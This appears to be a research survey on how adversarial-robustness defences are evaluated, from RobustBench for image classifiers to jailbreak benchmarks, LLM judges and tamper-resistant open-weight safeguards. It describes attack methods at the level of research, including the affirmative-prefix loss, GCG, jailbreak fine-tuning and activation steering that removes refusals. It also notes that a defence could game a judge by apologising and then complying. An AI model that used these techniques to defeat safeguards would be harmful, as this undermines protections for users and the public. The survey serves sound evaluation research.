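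By 2021 RobustBench contained more than 120 evaluations. The top CIFAR-10 network for changes of up to 8 brightness levels had 66.56% robust accuracy and 92.23% accuracy on unaltered images. The best entries were all variants of adversarial training, with improvements such as extra training data. For the top three, no attack brought accuracy more than 0.06 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure.

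In July 2026 RobustBench was still the most widely used standard benchmark for adversarial robustness, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones. The newest robust networks are closer to ordinary networks in accuracy on unaltered images than the early ones were, but the gap is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. RobustBench lists only robust networks, so its tables do not show this gap.

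### An excluded defence: dent

The rules exclude all defences that make random choices, purify an image before classifying it (as Defense-GAN does), or adapt the classifier to each new input.

Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021), in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*, introduced a defence of this third kind called dent, short for defensive entropy minimisation. For each batch of images, dent adjusts a small number of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. If p_c is the probability that the network gives to class c, dent minimises the entropy

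H = − Σ p_c · log p_c

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. Lowering it moves predictions away from the boundaries between classes, while an attacker tries to move them across. Dent takes 30 gradient steps on each batch and resets the parameters before the next. A version called dent+ gives each image its own parameters and needs only six steps.

Wang and colleagues found that adding dent to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.5% to 74.7%, and dent+ raised it to 82.3%. Those figures would have put the defence well ahead of everything on the leaderboard, but the rule against optimisation disqualified it. Wang and colleagues suggested that progress might require a new benchmark with rules for defences that adapt.

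Wang and colleagues attribute dent's success to a "last move advantage": dent updates the network after receiving the attacker's image, so the attacker's gradient is out of date. But a white-box attacker knows how dent updates the network and can run the same update on a private copy before choosing an image. The out-of-date gradient therefore suggests that AutoAttack is a poor test of dent. Wang and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, one that prepared images against the network without dent and one that mixed adversarial images with ordinary ones, but neither simulates dent's response to the finished image.

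*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) tested dent with attacks designed for defences that adapt to their test inputs. It concluded that dent's robustness had been overestimated and that AutoAttack is not effective against such defences.

### Nine more defences that adapt at test time

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) examined nine other defences that break the third rule. The team included Hein and Evan Shelhamer, one of dent's designers. They built an adaptive attack for each defence and compared the result with the accuracy of the same network without the defence. The table shows six of the nine, all on CIFAR-10.

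| What the defence does to each input | Reported | Re-measured | Network without the defence | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes its features through a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Shifts the image towards the class the network predicts | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Removes what a second network recognises as tampering | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure that natural images share | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
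| Makes predictions agree across altered copies of the image | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Adds noise, then cleans the image with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

All nine papers had overestimated the accuracy of their defences, which fell by more than half in four cases. Five defences were built on networks that were already robust. None improved its network, and four made it worse. The other four were built on networks with little or no robustness and added some, but less than adversarial training would have.

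The second defence in the table is the easiest to analyse. It pushes the image towards whatever class the network already predicts, so it almost never changes the prediction and cannot correct a wrong one. It does make the network report high confidence nearly everywhere, which flattens the loss and makes attacks that rely on scores less effective. The team used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and got 66.6% both with and without the defence.

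The first defence shows how AutoAttack can mislead when used outside the class it was built for. The defence's designers had used AutoAttack to make adversarial images against the undefended network, then tested the full system on them. But by default AutoAttack returns the original photograph when it fails, and it often fails on a robust network, so most of the images were unaltered. In the re-evaluation, this procedure gave 60.9% accuracy, an apparent gain of seven points over the network alone. When the team transferred the strongest altered images instead, accuracy was 52.2%, which is 1.7 points below the network alone.

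These results support the third rule, since admitting such defences could have ranked them above better ones. They also show that adaptive attacks can measure defences that the leaderboard excludes. But the best attack differed from one defence to another, and the team could not offer a standard procedure for all of them.

### Stronger attacks on admitted defences

AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate the robustness of a defence that satisfies all three rules. For example, k-WTA is deterministic, has non-zero gradients and does no optimisation at test time. AutoAttack measured 18.50% accuracy on the adversarially trained version. When Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced it almost to zero with an attack designed for k-WTA. This case led to the leaderboard's warning,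 and in 2021 k-WTA was the only entry that triggered it. But the warning depends on Square Attack finding adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, so a defence that stopped all four attacks would not trigger it.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, found a less obvious problem in adversarially trained networks. Many attacks maximise the margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. An attacker can increase it by raising the first score or lowering the second, but a change to the input that helps one aim may hinder the other. In the paper's example, the attacker may move a single input value by up to 2 in either direction. PGD moves it right because that lowers the correct class's score quickly, but the wrong class's score falls too and the classifier stays correct. Moving it left would have caused an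 error.

In each restart, the margin decomposition attack spends 20 steps on one of the two scores that make up its loss, then 80 steps on the full loss. The next restart begins with the other score. The tests covered 17 networks with different forms of adversarial training. On six of these, the attack lowered accuracy by over 2 points more than the best competing single attack did, and the largest gap was 6.41 points.

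Label smoothing, which trains a network to give some probability to every wrong class, is one technique that can make PGD overestimate robustness. Adding it to standard adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under the margin decomposition attack fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. The gain of nearly six points therefore came from PGD overestimating robustness by more, even though both networks would satisfy RobustBench's rules.

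AutoAttack had already found most of what PGD missed. Margin decomposition alone was weaker than the full AutoAttack on all 17 networks. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with margin decomposition and a targeted version of it, accuracy was lower on 13 networks, the same on two and higher on two. The largest reduction was 0.40 points. The new combination changed the ranking of only three networks, reversing their order, and AutoAttack had put all three between 36.46% and 36.65%. Differences of a few tenths of a point on the leaderboard are therefore too small to show which defence is better. Differences of several points usually remain when the attack changes, except for unusual designs such as k-WTA.

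### Fair ranking or a push towards adversarial training?

The three rules make the ranking fairer among admitted defences, but an excluded defence gets no score, so its absence from the leaderboard is not evidence that it is weak. Randomised smoothing, for example, adds random noise to the image many times and combines the answers. This makes it possible to prove that small changes to the image cannot alter the result. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can be useful in this way, but their second rule excludes randomised smoothing.

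Adversarial training satisfies all three rules without extra work, so a designer who wants a place on the leaderboard has an obvious reason to improve it rather than try something the organisers will reject. The top entries in 2021 are consistent with the rules having this effect, but they don't prove it, because only adversarial training held up in 2018 too, when Athalye and colleagues tested defences without such rules.

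The organisers accept that their rules may bias the leaderboard. They consider it "more important that the robustness evaluation is reliable" than that every defence can enter, and they promise to lift a rule once a reliable standard test exists for the defences it excludes. Two years later, Croce and Hein co-wrote the re-evaluation of test-time defences, which warned that the restrictions "may unnecessarily limit the development of robust models". That paper did not provide the standard test the organisers need before they drop the third rule.

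Designers of excluded defences can still make the comparison used in that re-evaluation, measuring the same network with and without the defence and recording the extra running time. If the network alone satisfies the rules, AutoAttack gives a fairly reliable figure for its robust accuracy. The figure for the full defence still depends on how good an adaptive attack someone can build.

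## The case that language models have removed the shared problem

RobustBench can rank image classifiers because every entry faces the same problem. The attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, success means a wrong label, and gradient search finds most of the errors. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on language models has lost all three advantages, which makes its problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. Two of the four, Carlini and Tramèr, had spent years breaking image defences.

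### What image research had

There is no formula for deciding when a language model's reply is harmful. People often can't tell either, because a non-expert who reads bomb instructions does not know whether the bomb would work. Some harmful outputs also reveal nothing about a model's security. A user who pastes in dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output but learns nothing new. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

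Researchers limited pixel changes because the right answer depends on the picture. Replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog changes the correct label, so they allowed only changes too small to alter what the picture shows. Jailbreaks have no equivalent limit, because a model should refuse to explain how to build a weapon whatever the prompt. Attackers can use role-play, long conversations or strings of gibberish. The set S(x) of permitted inputs then contains every possible text, and in the worst case over that set, the attacker probably succeeds against almost any current model. If so, defences differ mainly in how hard it is to find a prompt that works.

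Finding an adversarial prompt is harder than finding an adversarial image. PGD relies on small steps, but text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words) with nothing in between. The attacker also needs a loss to maximise, and there is no ready-made loss for harm. Attackers commonly substitute the probability that the reply opens with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, I can help you with that". Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random, and cite work from 2024 in which people writing prompts by hand did better than automated methods.

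The argument about undefined harm is weaker for prompt injection. If the injected instruction is to send an email, the evaluator can check whether the agent sent one. However, the attacker can still write anything, and a realistic test needs an environment with working tools, where the model may act many times before the attack succeeds or fails.

### How judges distort comparisons

Early studies scored jailbreaks by searching replies for fixed phrases. Most studies now use another language model as the judge, and the choice of judge can reverse a comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes one jailbreak tested on two Anthropic models. Its success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge.

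*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured such errors on 596 replies that people had labelled for HarmBench, a shared test suite for language-model attacks. Precision is the share of the replies flagged by a judge that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. It follows that

measured success rate = true success rate × recall / precision

A classifier trained for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so its estimate on these replies would be about 1.17 times the true rate. Three general chat models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The chat model with the lowest recall would give an estimate less than a tenth of the true rate, and the one with the highest would give 70% to 80% of it.

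A judge's precision and recall depend on how a reply is written, so they can differ between defences, and using the same judge for every defence doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. Adding harmless framing around unchanged harmful text changed the chat models' verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. A single sentence of refusal at the start changed 39% to 88% of verdicts. A defence that only taught a model to apologise before complying could therefore score much better without preventing any harm.

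Rando and colleagues point out a further problem when a defence filters replies with something similar to the judge. Suppose an attack gets 100 harmful replies from an undefended model, and the judge recognises 70 of them. One defence blocks exactly those 70. Another uses an unrelated filter that blocks 80 of the 100, including 56 of the 70 that the judge recognises and 24 of the 30 that it misses.

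| Defence | Harmful replies that get through | Replies the judge flags | Measured success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that copies the judge | 30 | 0 | 0% | 30% |
| Unrelated filter | 20 | 14 | 14% | 20% |

The filter that copies the judge gets a perfect score, although it lets through more harm than the other defence. Using the same judge for both defences causes this error, and using the same attack on two image classifiers can cause a similar one.

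Researchers can choose a judge that rarely gives false alarms. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared candidates on 100 labelled examples. Three openly available judges agreed with the labels about 80% of the time, but one had a false-alarm rate of 23%. The study chose Llama Guard because it had the lowest false-alarm rate and anyone can download it to repeat the experiments. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) replaces the single open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks, and also accepts missed jailbreaks to avoid false alarms. A judge with no false alarms would make the measured success rate a lower bound on the true one again. The bound could still be much looser for one defence than for another, and an attacker might learn to exploit the new procedure too.

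### Closed models that change without notice

Many leading models are available only through a company's interface, and the company may update them without saying so. Suppose one team reports in March that its attack succeeds 40% of the time on such a model. In September, another team tries a different attack on a model of the same name and reports 30%. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the later attack is weaker or the company patched the model in between, because they can't rerun the March experiment.

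Outsiders often don't know exactly what they are testing, because filters may screen the prompt before it reaches the model and the reply afterwards. They can measure what the whole system lets through on a particular day, but they can't run the white-box test that would show why an attack failed.

### Open-weight models meant to resist fine-tuning

When a company releases a model's weights, anyone can keep a fixed copy, so experiments are repeatable. However, an attacker can also change the weights. A short run of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Some designers have therefore tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

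An attacker on a language model may be allowed to change both the prompt and the weights. Image research had no equivalent of this threat model, because an attacker who could retrain a classifier could just make it inaccurate. Rando and colleagues note that the weight space often has about 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input space, and that the evaluator has many more settings to choose.

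The evaluator must pick the training data D, the learning rate η (which controls how far each update moves the weights), the number of steps n and the random seed s (which affects, among other things, the order of the examples). Write T(w; D, η, n, s) for the weights that result from fine-tuning the released weights w, and H for the harmfulness of a model. Worst-case harmfulness is then

H*(w) = max over allowed D, η, n, s of H( T(w; D, η, n, s) )

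An evaluation tries only a few combinations of these settings, so it can leave an attack gap here too.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-tested two safeguards, RepNoise and TAR. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful questions resemble random noise. TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2025), starts with a similar step, then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that these attacks fail. The re-tested version of TAR was meant to remove specialised dangerous knowledge. Its designers measured that knowledge with a multiple-choice test that had four options per question, so guessing gives 25%.

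Qi and colleagues used the designers' released models, code and attack settings, and ran each attack five times with different seeds. TAR's designers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the new runs, the highest accuracy in five runs exceeded 60% for each of the three attacks, close to the model's score before TAR. At two of the three learning rates used against RepNoise, the most harmful of the five runs was about as harmful as a run on the undefended model.

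The designers' results all fell within the range of the new runs, so they were real but lucky. The RepNoise code did not shuffle the training examples, so repeating the attack always gave the same result. If an attack works on 40% of seeds, a single run has a 60% chance of missing the weakness, but five runs have only an 8% chance of all missing it (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). A safeguard tested once will therefore tend to look better than an equally weak one tested five times.

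Other choices affected the results too. The attacks on both safeguards became more reliable when they used common training software instead of the designers' own. Changing how the learning rate varied over the run also made the attack on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues found that TAR made the first few updates unstable, which could ruin the attacker's training run, and that steadier training avoided the problem. This resembles gradient masking in image classifiers, because the safeguard interfered with the attacker's search but left the knowledge in place.

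Evaluators raised the test score of an early version of TAR without fine-tuning it. The score was about 25% when they took the model's most probable answer letter, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and extracted answers from its full replies. A later version fixed this weakness but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. Fine-tuning on data without the restricted knowledge also largely restored the test score, which is hard to explain if TAR had removed that knowledge.

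Averaging results over many attacks can also hide the few that succeed. The TAR paper reported a mean over 28 "adversaries", 20 of which used the same fine-tuning approach on the same data with different settings. The most effective kind of attack accounted for only two of the 28. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the mean would be 27.5%, which suggests that the safeguard works, even though an attacker would use one of the two that succeed.

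### Later tests of the same kind of safeguard

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to make such comparisons systematic. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, and searched over 40 combinations of settings for each model-attack pair. From each search they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general-knowledge test. Without that limit, a search can select models that comply with everything but are too weak to be much use to an attacker. One model's score fell from 59% to 18% when the limit was removed.

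Every model failed against at least one attack, with harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score for one Llama model by 0.12, so a ranking by harmfulness alone would have counted it as progress. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general-knowledge test, against 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of this drop came from not following the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

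Hossain and colleagues also tuned two safeguards against a deliberately weakened attack. One of them, Booster, reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. Against the full-strength attack, no version of either safeguard got harmfulness below 0.82. Such a safeguard may be worth having against careless or limited tampering, but its designer needs to state that limit.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used two well-known attacks that need no training to test TAR and SEAM, a safeguard designed to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. On one benchmark and one Llama model, the stronger attack raised the success rate from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR, counting a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the attack worked. With one version chosen at random, the rates were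 4% for SEAM and 5% for TAR, so an evaluator who tried only one would have judged the safeguards about equal.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because users who run a model themselves have easier ways to get round its safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead proposes leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. Hossain and colleagues focused on safeguards that rely on refusal, so their results have little bearing on this approach.

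The later studies support Rando and colleagues' view that evaluations of these safeguards easily go wrong. But TamperBench also gives some reason for optimism about comparing safeguards. It fixed the attacks, the scoring and the permitted loss of capability, and tested many models on equal terms even though the attacker could change the weights.

### Four replies

Rando and colleagues discuss four reasons to reject their pessimism. Some researchers think the field has finally taken on the right problem. Limits on pixel changes were always a simplification. Researchers could have set similar limits for text, such as a fixed-length addition to the prompt, but they mostly chose to study attackers who can write anything, as real ones can. That realism is a good reason to look for real weaknesses, but it does not make two defences easier to compare.

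Others argue that stopping jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images. A classifier has to recognise guacamole and never call a cat guacamole, while a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. But an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. Some defences check a model's internal activations for signs of harmful behaviour and block that behaviour whatever the prompt. Rando and colleagues compare these defences with detectors for adversarial images, which looked promising until new attacks defeated them.

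Companies may not need a robust model if they surround it with enough filters and monitoring. Rando and colleagues accept that such layers protect users, but they object that complicated, secret systems prevent outsiders from running rigorous adaptive tests. This is a problem for measurement more than for safety, since a company can reduce harm without outsiders knowing by how much.

Newer models seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true on average, but they see little improvement in the worst case. Developers often train models on known attacks, so those attacks should succeed less often even if the models can't resist new ones. A rare successful attack also matters more as models become able to do more damage.

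### Small problems with formal definitions

Rando and colleagues want researchers to say whether a paper is about real-world security or scientific understanding. A security paper can be valuable without a precise definition of harm if it shows that an attack causes a clear and immediate danger. For scientific work, they recommend "formal, well-defined sub-problems" that serve the purpose pixel limits served for images. They argue that if researchers cannot solve these sub-problems, there is little hope of solving the broader problem.

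They do not specify such a problem in detail, but one is easy to construct. The attacker may add up to 20 tokens to a fixed request sent to an open-weight model, and succeeds if the reply begins with a particular sentence. The set of permitted inputs is now finite, a string comparison replaces the judge, and anyone can repeat the test. But the third advantage of image research is still missing. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions of full length, and gradients remain a poor guide for searching them. Two teams could still get different results because one searched better.

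Restricting the problem to short additions to a prompt would also exclude much of what makes real attacks work, such as role-play and persuasion over a long conversation. Designers might then spend years improving defences against those additions, as image researchers have done with small pixel changes. Even that restricted problem remains largely unsolved after a decade.

A narrow test is still useful if every robust model would pass it, because failing it then proves that a model is not robust. Rando and colleagues describe the pixel limit as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. The 20-token limit also qualifies, since a real attacker could add 20 tokens. The rule about the opening sentence does not qualify, because a safe model could fail the test by beginning with the agreeable sentence and then refusing to give any harmful information.

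## The case that shared frameworks can already compare language-model defences

Rando and colleagues want to work on problems small enough to define exactly. Other researchers have kept the broad problem of jailbreaks and standardised the test instead. They think two defences can be usefully compared without knowing the worst case.

The measured success rate of a jailbreak depends on the target model, the harmful requests, the attack and its budget, the defence, and the judge. If an evaluator changes only the defence, any difference beyond chance must come from the defence. This supports a limited claim, such as "against this attack, on this model, defence A stopped 20 more requests in every 100 than defence B". A company running a chatbot can act on that claim, because many people who misuse the chatbot will probably copy an existing jailbreak instead of inventing one.

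### What HarmBench and JailbreakBench standardise

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. These papers rarely compared the same methods, and they overlooked the length of the target model's reply. When evaluators scored replies by searching for fixed phrases, changing the length could shift the success rate by up to 30%. So two papers could report different success rates for the same attack on the same model because one cut the replies shorter.

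HarmBench fixes the length of model responses at 512 tokens and supplies 510 harmful behaviours. Of these, 200 are simple requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with supporting documents and 110 come with an image. Researchers may tune their attacks and defences on 100 of them but must keep the other 410 for the final test. Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether candidate judges could correctly judge awkward cases, such as a reply that refuses at first and then complies. They ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences, and found that no attack or defence worked well everywhere and that larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

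*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. One harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks which businesses have illegally used charitable donations. A defence that blocks every mention of charity would wrongly refuse the second request. The benchmark also uses a fixed judge and publishes the attack prompts, replies and verdicts so that other researchers can check them.

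HarmBench supplies standard attacks, but JailbreakBench deliberately doesn't. Chao and colleagues expect attackers to need different methods for different defences, and warn that prompts developed on an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. Their leaderboard therefore accepts adaptive attacks. This lets attackers tailor their methods to each defence, but a skilled attacker may target one defence while nobody targets another.

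### Nine defences against twenty attacks

Hong and colleagues built a platform with 20 attacks and nine defences, and reviewed 272 studies in a revision that covers work up to May 2026. They describe each result by its model, attack, defence, set of requests and judge, and the settings of each. Two results are directly comparable only if everything except the part being compared matches, including the settings.

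Six of their eleven models were available only through a company's interface. On these they could run the 16 attacks and five defences that need no access to the model's internals. They ran all 20 attacks and nine defences on the other five models, which had open weights. Counting "no attack" and "no defence" as options, this gives 6 × 17 × 6 + 5 × 21 × 10 = 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence, each tested on the same 100 requests. They ran the attacks against the whole defended system, so an attack that revises its prompts after seeing replies could adapt to the defence.

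The table shows the averages for the open-weight models. Without a defence, the attacks produced harmful replies to about 38% of requests, and the models answered 73.8% of ordinary multiple-choice questions correctly.

| Defence | What it does | Harmful replies | Change in multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Replaces replies that contain listed phrases | 2.5% | −34.0 points |
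| PrimeGuard | Estimates the intent and risk of each prompt and handles it accordingly | 6.9% | −4.0 |
| Input filter | Removes listed words, such as "bomb", from prompts | 7.4% | −55.2 |
| Back-translation | Reconstructs the prompt from the model's reply | 10.3% | −58.7 |
| JailGuard | Compares replies to altered copies of the prompt | 17.5% | −11.0 |
| SmoothLLM | Randomly alters copies of the prompt | 30.5% | +1.4 |
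| Perplexity filter | Rejects replies that the model finds improbable | 34.9% | −0.8 |
| GradSafe | Looks for signs of a malicious prompt in the model's gradients | 36.8% | −3.0 |
| RPO | Adds optimised safety text to the prompt | 41.2% | −1.8 |

Hong and colleagues also ran five of these defences on the company-hosted models, where the order was the same except that the input filter and back-translation changed places. The output filter again came first and SmoothLLM last. The two orders would be unlikely to agree so closely if differences between attack gaps were pure noise, but both tests used many of the same attacks and could miss the same weaknesses.

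A ranking by harmful replies alone would favour the output filter, which blocks so many replies that the model becomes much less useful. PrimeGuard let through 4.4 points more harm, but its loss of accuracy was 30 points smaller. The multiple-choice test still understates how much PrimeGuard reduces usefulness, because the defence also lowered the share of instructions that the models followed in open-ended tasks by 9.9 points.

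RPO shows how much an average can depend on the choice of attacks. It lowered the success rate of two attacks by 36.2 points each but raised that of four others by 14.6 to 25.5 points. A suite with only the first two would have made RPO look like a strong defence. Even whether RPO raised or lowered the average success rate depended on the judge.

Average and worst-case results can also rank models differently. Averaged across the 16 attacks that need no internal access, GPT-4.1 gave harmful replies 38.9% of the time and Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash 46.1%. Under the most effective attack on each model, the rates were 94% for GPT-4.1 and 86% for Doubao. GPT-4.1 therefore looks safer against an attack picked at random from this suite, but less safe against someone who tries every attack and keeps the best.

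Some attacks made models less likely to give harmful replies. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, complied with 55.2% of harmful requests in plain language but gave harmful replies to only 24.8%, on average, after the same 16 attacks had rewritten them. Some rewritten requests used code or reversed words that the model couldn't decode. An evaluator who reported only the second figure would mistake this failure to decode requests for safety, so Hong and colleagues also report the success rate on plain requests.

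They don't offer a universal ranking. For example, one family of attacks on company-hosted models appeared to lead by 2.3 points, but it trailed by 1.7 when they left out a single attack, CodeChameleon. The results were similarly unstable when they grouped the defences by type. Their framework supports statements about particular defences under particular conditions better than general statements such as "output filtering beats changing the prompt".

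### CASCADE's five fairness rules

In September 2026, Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 19 attacks and 15 defences in order to choose good combinations. Their attacker sends single prompts and sees only the text of the replies, so the results don't measure white-box robustness. They set five rules:

1. Every attacker has the same powers. It controls the user's prompt but cannot change the operator's instructions to the model.
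2. Attacks of the same kind get the same number of queries to the target model.
3. Defences must preserve the quality of ordinary replies. Luo and Han keep the candidates that rank highest on quality within comparable groups, because they found it hard to justify a fixed cut-off.
4. Each attack keeps its original query budget when it faces a defence.
5. The final choice weighs security, reply quality and efficiency together.

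The second rule needs a success rate that treats repeated attempts and different versions of an attack alike. Let D be the set of harmful requests, and let I equal 1 when the judge counts an attempt as successful. With n for the attempt and v for the version of the attack, the measure is

ASR = (1/|D|) · Σ over d in D of max over n, v of I(d, n, v)

A request counts as jailbroken if any permitted attempt succeeds. Attacks that disguise the request get 36 queries. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, can try each of its three versions up to 12 times, and MultiJail, which translates the request into nine languages, can try each translation up to four times. The limit on attempts matters because repeating a request can be enough to make an attack succeed. On undefended models, plain requests succeeded 22.67% of the time with five attempts and 36.83% with 80.

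No single defence was best on every measure. WildGuard, a model that screens prompts, reduced attack success by 79.9% but lowered reply quality by 9.6%. The much smaller Prompt Guard reduced attack success by 54.0% and quality by only 0.8%. Luo and Han used two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, to choose three combinations to recommend. They then tested these combinations on two newer models with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, only 13.5% of which overlapped with the original set.

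| Combination | Reduction on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | Reduction on GPT-5.4-mini | Reduction on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Two input guards chosen to save memory | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

The order stayed the same when both the models and the requests changed, although the top two were nearly tied on Gemini. This is some of the best evidence that a shared framework can give results that hold beyond its original test.

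However, Luo and Han used the same five attacks throughout. They chose representative attacks that had succeeded on undefended models, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at particular defences. They considered choosing attacks separately for each defence, but thought this could look like cherry-picking. Testing every attack against every defence would have required too many resources. One of the five is called "Adaptive", but in this study it was a ready-made template and suffix from an earlier paper, not designed for the combinations under test.

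### Tools for attackers who have the weights

White-box tests need more than a shared list of prompts, because the attacker has to search for new prompts using the model's gradients or change the model itself. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) provides common software for this work and reports bugs in existing tools, including errors in how they formatted conversations and generated several replies at once. Fixing these bugs raised attack success by up to 28%, so a defence could have looked stronger only because the attacker's software was faulty. A companion package, JudgeZoo, provides tested versions of 13 judges.

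Shared software doesn't guarantee strong white-box attacks. Hong and colleagues' platform has four attacks that use a model's internals, including Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to choose tokens to add to a request. On the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the best of the four succeeded 78% of the time, while GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly rewrites prompts and needs no internal access, succeeded 97% of the time. As with thermometer encoding, the higher success rate without internal access shows that the white-box attacks were weak.

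TamperBench collects attacks that change a model's weights or its internal activations. Hossain and colleagues found that the most harmful of these was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on examples containing jailbreak prompts. But a common suite can still miss attacks outside a safeguard's assumed threat model. According to Kuo and colleagues, earlier evaluations of TAR and SEAM missed such attacks.

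*MechAudit-40* (2026) extends white-box auditing to 40 attack mechanisms, and its release links records of each model's behaviour to traces of its internal computations.

### How scattered the literature is

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the field public benchmarks cover. They collected 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers and merged them into 2,521 groups. They then sorted types of attack into a grid of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's aims: to obtain harmful text, hijack tools, steal information or disrupt the service. The six columns are the kinds of protection an attack gets around.

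HarmBench covers four cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection against models that use tools, both cover the same two cells, neither of which HarmBench covers. Iyer and colleagues' table shows this overlap, although they say that none of the three benchmarks overlap. Together, the three cover at most six cells, or 25% of the grid. Adding JailbreakBench and two more benchmarks filled no new cells. There may therefore be no common attack on which to compare a jailbreak defence tested on HarmBench with a prompt-injection defence tested on AgentDojo.

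The 25% figure counts every cell equally, whether it contains one type of attack or 125. The benchmarks cover about 80% of attack types, because they test the most-studied parts of the grid. The higher figure is more informative for comparing ordinary jailbreak defences, while the lower one is more informative for someone worried about neglected threats.

Inconsistent names also make comparison harder. GCG appeared under 29 names across 376 papers, and AutoDAN, another automated jailbreak, under 11 names across 259. One name can also refer to different methods. The "perplexity filter" on Hong and colleagues' platform checks possible replies, while Luo and Han's checks the user's prompt, so readers cannot tell from their results which study tested the filter better. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, found similar divisions in work on diffusion models,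 which generate data by removing noise. Four research communities used these models for attack or defence, each with its own vocabulary, threat models and benchmarks.

None of the six benchmarks in the audit has an entry in the column for attacks on model internals. One such attack adds a vector to the model's activations while the model writes a reply. In one study, this reduced Vicuna-7B's refusal rate from 82% to 2%. HarmBench does, however, test one form of white-box search, because it includes GCG, which uses the model's gradients. Iyer and colleagues file GCG's results under obfuscation because the prompts it finds are odd strings of tokens that can get past an input filter. The audit also excludes changes to a model's weights, and TamperBench was not among the six benchmarks.

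The audit has other weaknesses. Iyer and colleagues work for Palo Alto Networks, a security company that may have a commercial interest in showing gaps in public testing. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the attacks and classified most of them. In a check of 200 classifications, people judged 92% to be correct, but a second language model chose the same cell only 80.5% of the time. These errors affect the counts of attacks more than they affect the 25% figure, because Iyer and colleagues assigned the benchmarks to cells by reading their documentation. But the grid itself is debatable, because it lists no published type of attack in one of the two cells that InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover.

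### What a common framework leaves unequal

A shared framework can remove several causes of fragmentation. If every defence is tested on the same requests, none can score better because its designers chose easier ones. Using one judge with one set of instructions prevents differences in scores that come from evaluators choosing different judges, though that judge may still make more mistakes on one defence than on another. Published code and a fixed label for each method solve most of the naming problem, provided the code does what the original paper describes.

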